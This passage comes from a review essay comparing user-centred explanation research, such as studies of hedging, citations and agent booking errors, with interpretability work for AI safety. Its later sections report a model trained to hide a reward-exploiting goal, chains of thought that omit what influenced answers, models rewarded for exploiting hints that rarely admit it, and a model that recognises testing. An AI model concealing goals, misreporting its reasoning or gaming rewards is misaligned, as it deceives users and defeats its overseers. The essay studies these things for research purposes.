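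Parts of the roadmap are dated. It mentions in passing that a language model might buy something through a shopping service, and that explaining the purchase would require information about both. Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions for a user, have made this common. The four approaches mostly help people judge a model or an output, but someone whose agent is about to spend money also needs to know how to stop it. The roadmap partly addresses this by warning that transparency without control frustrates users.

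### Explaining around a model that nobody can open

Ehsan and Riedl argued in 2024 that opening the black box was no longer a realistic goal for most users of language models. Ehsan had asked ChatGPT to summarize a paper that he and Riedl had written. The summary was coherent, but it named the wrong authors and added a third, "cultural" dimension to a framework that had only two. Ehsan almost missed the added dimension, even though he had co-written the paper.

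Ehsan could not inspect ChatGPT to find out what had gone wrong, and Ehsan and Riedl doubt that inspecting it would have helped. OpenAI had published research on what makes individual neurons in a model respond, but a student who learned what activates neuron 2142 would still not know how to use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan and Riedl propose judging an explanation by whether it is actionable, meaning that it helps the user make more informed choices about what to do next.

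Ehsan and Riedl suggest three ways to explain a model without examining its internals. The first is social transparency, the second is to study the model from its inputs and outputs, and the third is seamful design, which they compare to a map of the spots in a home where the Wi-Fi does not reach. In the second approach, a system could break a user's question into smaller related ones, including some that the user can check. If a model gets the easy questions about a medicine wrong, the user has reason to doubt its answer to the hard one. Correct answers to the easy questions offer less reassurance, since the model could still get the hard one wrong. Ehsan and Riedl cite a demonstration that challenging a model with questions helped users decide whether to trust its answers.

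The claim that outsiders cannot inspect these models was too broad even in 2024, because some developers publish their models' weights. Access to the weights mainly helps researchers, so the argument about students and other users still holds. Social transparency fits chatbots less well than it fits a pricing tool. Sellers could learn from one another because the tool gave them recommendations about similar sales, but two people rarely have the same conversation with a chatbot.

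They also observed that when a product combines a language model with other software, such as a web search, its developers can record the model's inputs and outputs. This observation has become more useful because an agent that uses many tools can leave a long record of this kind.

### What programmers asked about code generators

Programmers were among the first professionals to use generative models at work. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company. Seventeen had the job title software engineer, and most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects. Each group saw real output from a model that translated code between languages, completed unfinished code or wrote code from a description. Participants then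 listed what a fictional programmer would want to know.

The researchers sorted the questions into 11 categories, using the XAI Question Bank and Lim and Dey's earlier question types. The largest category, with about 16% of the questions, was about what to give the model. Participants asked, for example, how specific a request had to be, and whether to describe a whole problem at once or in small pieces. Questions about what the model could produce came next, followed by how it worked in general. "Why" questions were only seventh, although the designers in the original question bank study had often ranked them highest.

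Four categories had not been prominent in that earlier study:

| Category | What programmers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Input | What kinds of request the model can handle |
| Control | Whether they could set preferences, such as which software packages to use |
| System requirements and impact | Whether they could use it in a closed-source project, and how much energy it consumes |
| Limitations | Which situations it does not cover |

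The difference makes sense because a nurse does not write the input to a risk model, while a programmer can rewrite a request and try again. Liao, who took part in the study, later concluded with Vaughan that programmers mainly wanted explanations to help them write better prompts. The workshop format probably contributed too, because Alex was just starting to use the tool and had not yet seen many surprising results that could prompt a "why" question.

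Sun and colleagues also showed participants sketches of possible features. One had a wavy line under code the model was uncertain about. Participants thought the line would direct their attention to weak spots, but they also wanted to know why the model was uncertain, see alternatives, and run the uncertain part separately. Some wanted the system to stop and ask them what they meant.

The researchers chose scenarios because most software engineers had not yet used such tools. Programmers who now use them daily can answer some of the 2022 questions by trying things out, but they can't answer the questions about licenses and energy use that way.

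#### Which uncertainty to show

An interface that marks text with a wavy line where the model is unsure needs a definition of "unsure." The probability a language model assigns to each possible next word is often the wrong number to show, because different wordings can mean the same thing. Suppose a model asked about a patient's chest pain would answer "heart attack" 40% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 35% and "angina" 25%. The first two mean the same thing, so the model would give that diagnosis 75% of the time, although neither wording reaches 50%. The 75% measures only how consistently the model gives that diagnosis, which could still be wrong.

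Liao and Vaughan describe an experiment they ran with colleagues in which 30 programmers used a code completion tool. Highlighting the code to which the model had given the lowest probability brought little benefit, but programmers worked more efficiently when the tool highlighted the code they were most likely to change, as predicted by a second model trained on records of past edits.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

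A chatbot can express uncertainty in ordinary language. *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

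| Group | Participants | Gave the same answer as the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 94 | 77.6% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% |

The group without AI shows how often people would have reached the same answers on their own. Only the group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges. Hedges, particularly first-person ones, reduced reliance on wrong answers and made participants more accurate.

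The researchers added hedges to answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. It could help only by making people think again or check other sources, and participants were free to search the web. Outside an experiment, people who kept seeing hedges on correct answers would probably learn to ignore them. Hedging some answers could also make the others seem more certain. In the general-hedge group, agreement was 70.9% for hedged answers and 84.7% for unhedged ones. The latter is slightly above the 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge, but that difference may be due to chance.

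Small changes in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have nothing else to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. Reliance was 4% or less for most versions of "I'm not sure," 52% for "I'm pretty sure," 88% for "I'm sure" and 96% for "I am certain." These percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 judgments. Still, a developer who lets a model choose between "pretty sure" and "sure" may be unintentionally changing how much users rely on its answers.

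In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people used a language model to answer medical questions, and several complained that they could not tell how the system had produced its uncertainty values. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined." Many participants checked the answers whether or not they saw uncertainty information, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, while others simply trusted the AI. The interface displayed its checking tools prominently, which may have encouraged participants to check.

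### Explanations, sources and contradictions

When a chatbot answers a factual question, it usually adds supporting details that explain why the answer is supposed to be true, rather than how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses at least partly described how the system had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

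In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The researchers wrote the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

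| Theta's answer came with | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, so they helped when its answers were right but did harm otherwise. Sources helped in both cases, which brought people closer to appropriate reliance.

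The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people's behavior stayed the same, sources alone would lead to slightly more correct answers than sources with an explanation when the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of the answers correct with sources and an explanation, 69% with sources alone, and 90% by always following the chatbot. They would fall short of 90% partly because the questions were unusual and people had strong but mistaken intuitions about many of them.

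#### Contradictions as a warning

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

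Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. The result is based on only three questions, and the contradictions were easy to spot in a short paragraph. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes, readers will have fewer contradictions to warn them of those mistakes.

#### Most people did not open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked whenever they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source did better but still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the clicks did not necessarily cause the difference.

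Sources may also have influenced participants who didn't click on them. Some participants said that they found answers with links more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but broken or irrelevant links could make a chatbot seem just as credible.

The researchers took the sources from another product, Perplexity, because ChatGPT provided none for their questions in the summer of 2024, even with web browsing on. Many chatbots now cite sources routinely, so designers have to decide how to display them.

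### Where to put the sources

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways for a chatbot to show source details: in a list that users had to expand, in a card that opened when they hovered over a citation, at the end of each response, or in a sidebar next to the relevant sentence. Each of the 372 participants used one of these displays to research and write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. They had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four sources.

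The displays had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system or how transparent they thought it was. They did change what people did:

| Average per person | Expandable list | Pop-up card | End of response | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the pointer moved over a source card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Times they opened a source to read it | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |

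People glanced at the most sources with the sidebar and read for the longest time with the expandable list. Their reported trust did not differ between the displays, so asking only about trust would have missed these differences in reading.

When the chatbot cited few sources, people with the sidebar wrote lower-scoring essays than people with the expandable list. Their relative performance improved as the number of citations rose. According to the published estimates, sidebar users scored higher once there were more than roughly 20 citations, and an average session contained about 26. The researchers suggest that the sidebar helped people keep track of evidence that would otherwise have scrolled off the screen.

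This result is less certain than the data on clicks and reading time because a language model scored the essays and the number of citations depended partly on what participants asked. People who received many citations may therefore have differed in other ways. The study also required everyone to cite sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, which did not require this, most people ignored the sources, and a better sidebar might not make people use them.

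### Language models that explain charts

Developers can also use a language model to explain the output of an older XAI method. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, including a LIME explanation of heart-attack risk and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5.

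| Statement | Chart only | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| I trust the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Ratings rose for all seven charts, and rose most among people with the least experience of XAI. However, the study did not test participants' understanding. In the nutrition-app experiment, people also felt they understood more after reading an explanation with no useful content. Truss and colleagues did not include empty or incorrect text for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the explanations' content.

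The increase in trust is also hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In its text about the circuit board, it added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could trust the prediction more because of those figures without understanding the heatmap any better. Truss and colleagues calculate that most of the gain in trust was associated with a gain in felt understanding, but the same people gave both ratings at the same time, so this does not establish that one caused the other.

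Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, although their results were similar. *Explanation Navigator* provides stronger evidence that a language model can help people read such charts, because its users had to answer questions about what the charts did and did not show.

### Explanation as a conversation

Adding a written paragraph to a chart still gives everyone the same explanation. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers should study the whole exchange in which a person asks, misunderstands, asks again and perhaps gives up. They call this human-centered conversational XAI.

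One of the three scenarios concerns Margaret, a 72-year-old who uses an app to manage her medication. The app suggests that she discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, it lists fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91, and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the list twice and never mentions it to her doctor. The list is accurate, but a reply that started with her tiredness and offered to help her prepare a question for the doctor might have been more useful to her.

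In another scenario, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times. She is confused about which term to isolate first, which a human tutor might have found out by asking her to explain her reasoning. A test that showed students each explanation once and asked them to rate it would miss this failure, because the explanation is clear the first time.

The scenarios draw on earlier research but are not experiments, so they cannot show that a conversational reply would have led Margaret to speak to her doctor. Mathur and Desai also see a danger in the approach, which they illustrate with a third character, David, who is planning a cheap weekend outdoors with his child. A travel assistant recommends a destination and explains that it chose family-friendly parks because of what he had said earlier. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether his preferences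 influenced the choice or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterward. An explanation that refers to a user's own words can be especially persuasive, so conversational systems need a way to check the reasons they give.

### When an agent acts for the user

A traveler can ignore a bad recommendation from an AI assistant, but if the assistant also books the trip, the traveler may be left with a nonrefundable ticket. The organizers of the sixth HCXAI workshop argued that existing XAI methods fail to cover such agents, which plan several steps, use tools with real consequences and coordinate with other systems. Users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off and the risks of those actions. They also need to know why an agent is taking so long, which matters less when an answer appears in seconds.

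#### Booking a trip

Suppose David gives an agent a budget of $900 for two nights away with his child. The agent finds the cheapest flights, pays $480 for two nonrefundable tickets, and then looks for a room. The cheapest suitable one costs $240 a night, so the trip comes to $960. Flights to a different park would have cost $560, but rooms there cost $150 a night, so that trip would have come to $860.

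If David asks why the agent chose those flights, it can truthfully answer that they were the cheapest. A feature attribution might show that the word "budget" in his request influenced the choice. Neither explanation would reveal that the agent's mistake was paying for the flights before checking the price of a room. David could have noticed this in advance if the agent had shown him its planned steps in order.

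| Stage | David's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What will it do without asking me? | Its permissions and spending limit |
| Before | What will it pay for first, and can I cancel that? | A plan that marks the steps nobody can undo |
| During | Why is it taking so long? | The current step and what it is waiting for |
| During | Has it paid for anything yet? | A running list of purchases and costs |
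| After | Why did it choose these flights? | The options it received and the conditions it applied |
| After | What else did it do? | A record of accounts it opened, messages it sent and personal data it shared |
| After | What can I still change? | Cancellation terms, deadlines and a person to contact |

Several of these questions resemble those of the programmers in 2022, who also wanted to know what to ask for, what they could control and what the system's limits were. The last two rows add questions about changes in the world. If the agent gave a hotel website the child's date of birth, David needs to know, even if every booking was good.

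Much of this information can come from ordinary software records, without examining the model's internals. The records would show which flights a travel service offered and when the agent paid. They would not show why the model preferred one flight over another, but they could expose some false reasons. If the agent claimed to have compared the total cost of several trips, David or a support worker could see that it had not looked up any room prices before buying the tickets. The records would also show when the agent was not at fault, for instance if the travel service had never offered a cheaper flight.

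#### Designs that still need testing

The user studies above tested text, code and charts that people could examine before they acted. None of them involved an agent that could act while the user was doing something else, so designers of such agents can take ideas from these studies but can't assume the results will apply.

The agent could ask David to approve each step. If the booking takes 20 steps and he spends 30 seconds on each, he loses ten minutes and might as well book the trip himself. Asking only before the two payments would take one minute, but between them the agent could share his child's date of birth without asking. It would have to ask before any step he cannot undo, including sharing personal data. The programming experiment suggests another idea, highlighting the steps that users most often change.

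A complete record of the agent's actions would be useful in a dispute, but David may never open it, just as most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. The agent could instead put the important facts in its request for approval: the tickets cost $480, he cannot return them, and it has not yet found a room. Researchers could test this by giving people an agent that makes such mistakes on some trips and books others correctly. The researchers would then measure how many bad purchases people stopped, how many good ones they blocked, and how much time they spent.

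## How explanation research in HCI differs from interpretability for AI safety

An AI agent's purchase records do not show why the model preferred one flight to another. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such reasons in the model's internal computations. Many of them entered the field because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they want different things from an explanation than HCI researchers do.

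| | Explanation research in HCI | Interpretability for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who use an AI system or live with its decisions | Researchers and developers who have to judge whether a model is safe |
| Purpose | To help a person decide, learn or object | To find out what a model computes, including what it does not report |
| Object of study | People and a system working together in a particular place | The numbers and connections inside the model |
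| Test of success | The person acts better with the explanation than without it | Changing the computation changes the output as the researchers predicted |

The case for the HCI approach is that an explanation can affect a decision only if someone understands and uses it. The hospital model in the first section was completely transparent, and the nurse still didn't know whether it worked for patients on dialysis. A full account of a language model's computations would leave similar gaps and be far too long to read.

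The argument for the safety approach is that people can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of its language model Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it inside the model. Participants in a user study might have rated its explanations as clear and helpful.

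### Features, circuits and interventions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as Texas or smallness. Single neurons, the units that produce the numbers, often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features. A circuit is a group of connected features that strengthen or suppress one another between the input and the output.

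A feature that is active when the model gives an answer may have nothing to do with that answer. To find out, researchers change the feature and run the model again. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin." When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento." If Claude had memorized the answer to the whole question, the swap should have made no difference.

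An intervention can test a claim about how a model gets from input to output because it changes a step in between, whereas LIME changes only the input.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers used these methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Their technical account, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes two paths that run in parallel:

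1. On the rough path, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results into 95, which is the number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1," and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method. The researchers also traced the computation in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method.

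The researchers tested the exact path by intervening in a different task. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if that feature supplies the last digit.

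The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. The *Frogger* rationales had a similar origin.

#### Who can use the schoolbook answer

Claude's explanation is good for a student who wants to check the sum, because each step is correct and the same method works for 47 + 38. Hearing that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5 would help the student much less.

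Claude's explanation would mislead an engineer who wants to know why the model sometimes adds wrongly. If the model answered 85, the explanation would imply that it must have forgotten to carry the 1. But with the parallel paths, an estimate of 88 would also produce 85, and training the model to carry would not necessarily improve its estimates. The two accounts also predict different patterns of error, because a forgotten carry can cause errors only in sums that need one, while a bad estimate can cause them in any sum.

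Arithmetic is a harmless case because anyone can check the answer. Medical suggestions are harder to check, so evidence from inside the model may be more useful there. The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

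This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on a plausible diagnosis. The researchers warn that the case was a simple textbook one and does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. They also did not test whether seeing the diagnosis would help a doctor make better decisions, which an HCI researcher would want to know.

### What reasoning models leave out

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Users can read it as an explanation, and safety researchers hope to monitor it for signs of bad behavior. Monitoring works best if the chain of thought includes whatever influenced the answer.

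Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not treat detail as a sign of faithfulness.

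In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that looked like the model's own earlier answer.

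Low rates are therefore not a fixed property of reasoning models, but the percentages are less precise than they look. Young also classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two studies could come entirely from how the researchers judged the text.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing in their answers what they had recognized in their reasoning, though a shorter answer would also leave out more. A keyword match doesn't necessarily mean the model admitted that the hint mattered. Whatever the explanation, a user who reads only the answer learns much less about what influenced it than a researcher who also reads the chain of thought.

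Tests that use hints can reveal only the influences that researchers planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

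#### Is an incomplete account still worth monitoring?

A chain of thought that only partly describes a model's computation can still help a safety researcher if it tends to mention dangerous plans. Young cites an argument of this kind by Baker and colleagues, along with an experiment on logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern held elsewhere, most of the influences a monitor missed would be harmless.

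Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models did so more often but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Newer models may also have less need to write their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model does the important reasoning without writing it down, its chain of thought will leave out most of that reasoning, even if everything it includes is accurate.

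### Where the split came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, the same year Ehsan and Riedl named human-centered XAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that he wanted to distinguish his work on image models from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced an output. Researchers had begun to doubt whether those highlights were reliable. At about the same time, HCI researchers were criticizing feature attribution, partly because people misread it, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did. Dissatisfaction with similar tools thus led one group to study the inside of the model more closely and the other to study its users.

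Saphra and Wiegreffe mainly describe a split among researchers who study language models. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of these models since about 2016 and started a popular workshop in 2018. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability turned from images to language in 2021. Many newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that AI could threaten human existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and some opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. NLP researchers often did not know this work existed, and once they found out, they complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods.

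"Mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network. Others use the term for any study of a model's internals, for any work by the mechanistic interpretability community, or for all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that NLP researchers adopted the label partly because it appealed to students and funders.

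Accounts differ on how far mechanistic interpretability has spread. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that academics have not broadly adopted the term. But 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined dealt with mechanistic interpretability, slightly more than the share that dealt with feature attribution.

#### How much the communities read each other

Citation data suggest that explanation research was already divided. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a review that mapped 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers citing them, and found nine distinct communities. Interaction design was in one and methods for explaining classifiers were in another. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), which covers papers collected up to the end of 2022, notes that XAI communities in different fields seldom interact or share venues. It also found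 that psychology papers mostly influenced other XAI papers and rarely influenced research outside XAI.

These data predate most work on language models, and no one seems to have directly counted citations between HCI and mechanistic interpretability yet. The older maps make it plausible that researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work, but the maps can't show how often they do.

### Persuasive explanations and unused findings

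Safety researchers can object that HCI studies, including the *Frogger* studies, often judge explanations by how convincing they are, whether or not they are faithful. The objection is weaker when users can check the reasons themselves, as with the schoolbook sum, but when they can't, a deceptive model could give exactly the explanations that users rate highly.

Critics of interpretability research point out that few people have used its findings. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging the research by whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. They note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis relies on medically relevant signs, and that a developer can do little with the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together."

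Orgad and colleagues see several reasons for the lack of use:

- Journals and conferences accept a new method without evidence that it helps anyone.
- Many studies examine how a model predicts a single next word, while real answers run to hundreds.
- Most methods need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep secret.
- Researchers often don't compare their methods with simpler ones, and in one benchmark, prompting or further training often controlled a model's behavior better.

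Interpretability researchers have themselves criticized work in their field as not actionable enough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew this criticism from at least one reviewer.

Orgad and colleagues cite one success, a robotics project that traced a robot's performance back to individual training examples and removed the harmful ones. The project reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. This was worthwhile even without explaining anything to the robot's users.

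The 34 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues still relied mostly on older tools. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to help people, but exempt research that mainly aims to understand how neural networks work. This exemption is reasonable because basic science can take a long time to become useful, but it no longer applies when researchers justify such work by its benefits for safety.

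The findings may also be less faithful than they seem. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed could come from the tools rather than the model. In several experiments, the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved.

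### Explaining a model by talking with it

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself through conversation. The model would track what a person knows and finds confusing, then offer suitable explanations without waiting for the right question. The person would gradually understand better how the model works.

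Kim and colleagues' proposal resembles the conversational XAI that Mathur and Desai proposed from the HCI side. Mathur and Desai focus more on how timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings affect what a person takes from an explanation. Kim and colleagues want people to keep up with models that have learned things no human knows, and they value this understanding both for its own sake and for its use in a task.

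The addition example shows the weakness of the plan. A tutor could explain carrying until the student fully understood it, and the student would still have a false idea of how the model adds. Kim and colleagues accept that a cooperative conversation may miss important behavior, particularly in a model that deceives people, and they consider direct inspection of the internals better suited to high-stakes safety work.

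They also suggest doing both at once, which they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers would change the model's internals while asking it to explain what had changed. Suppose they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, and the model then answered 98. If its explanation still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, it would contradict a computation the researchers controlled. To deceive them, a model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it might not know they had.

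Explanations given in conversation would be difficult to evaluate, because each person's questions change the explanation and a repeat of the experiment may take a different course. A feature attribution looks the same to everyone, so two people can discuss whether it is right. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary that others can check, and using language models in place of some human participants. They still want to measure practical results, such as whether developers find a model's faults faster. These designs are hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

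### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went further toward testing with people. They studied AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. They extracted new chess concepts from inside the system and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied such positions, and all four became better at solving them.

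This study meets a demand from each field. The researchers took the concepts from the system's internals rather than from its descriptions of itself, and judged them by what people could do afterward. Chess suits this kind of study because a strong program can evaluate moves, whereas a doctor's decision may take years to prove right or wrong.

The study of four grandmasters shows that people can learn something from AlphaZero's concepts, but not how well the method would work for ordinary players. The grandmasters' better moves also don't prove that they understood a concept in the way AlphaZero uses it, because they might have learned a related idea that works in the same positions. A safety researcher who wanted to predict AlphaZero's next move would need to know which they had learned, though the difference would hardly matter to a chess player.

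### The turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on them. Neel Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary of his view that year.

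One reason was that simple methods had done well. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when researchers were testing it, which made its good behavior in tests hard to interpret. Steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations or removes one, addressed this problem more effectively than complex methods did.

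Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. One of its tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their preliminary results, it revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

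These teams now share HCI's view that an explanation should be useful for something, but they still mean useful to researchers. A lens can pass all their tests without anyone checking whether it helps a person monitoring a model stop more harmful actions or raise fewer false alarms.

One reader disagreed with the change in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries and asking others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so in advance. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results from everyone, but it gives a laboratory no way to tell which research will lead to an important discovery.

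Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the ambitious goal is closer than his colleagues think. Researchers had long cited a neuron that responded to both cats and cars as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He blames much of the apparent confusion on the design of early networks, and reports that with ordinary improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of the same image model are easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

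Other researchers doubt it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The two sides may mean different things by understanding, since a researcher can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them together produce an answer.

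### Watching people use interpretability tools

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer et al., 2026) identifies only two earlier studies that measured what steering does for people. One asked 12 participants mainly about a tool's usability. The other asked 190 people whether they noticed the emotion researchers had added to a model's text. Neither tested whether steering helped anyone do a task better.

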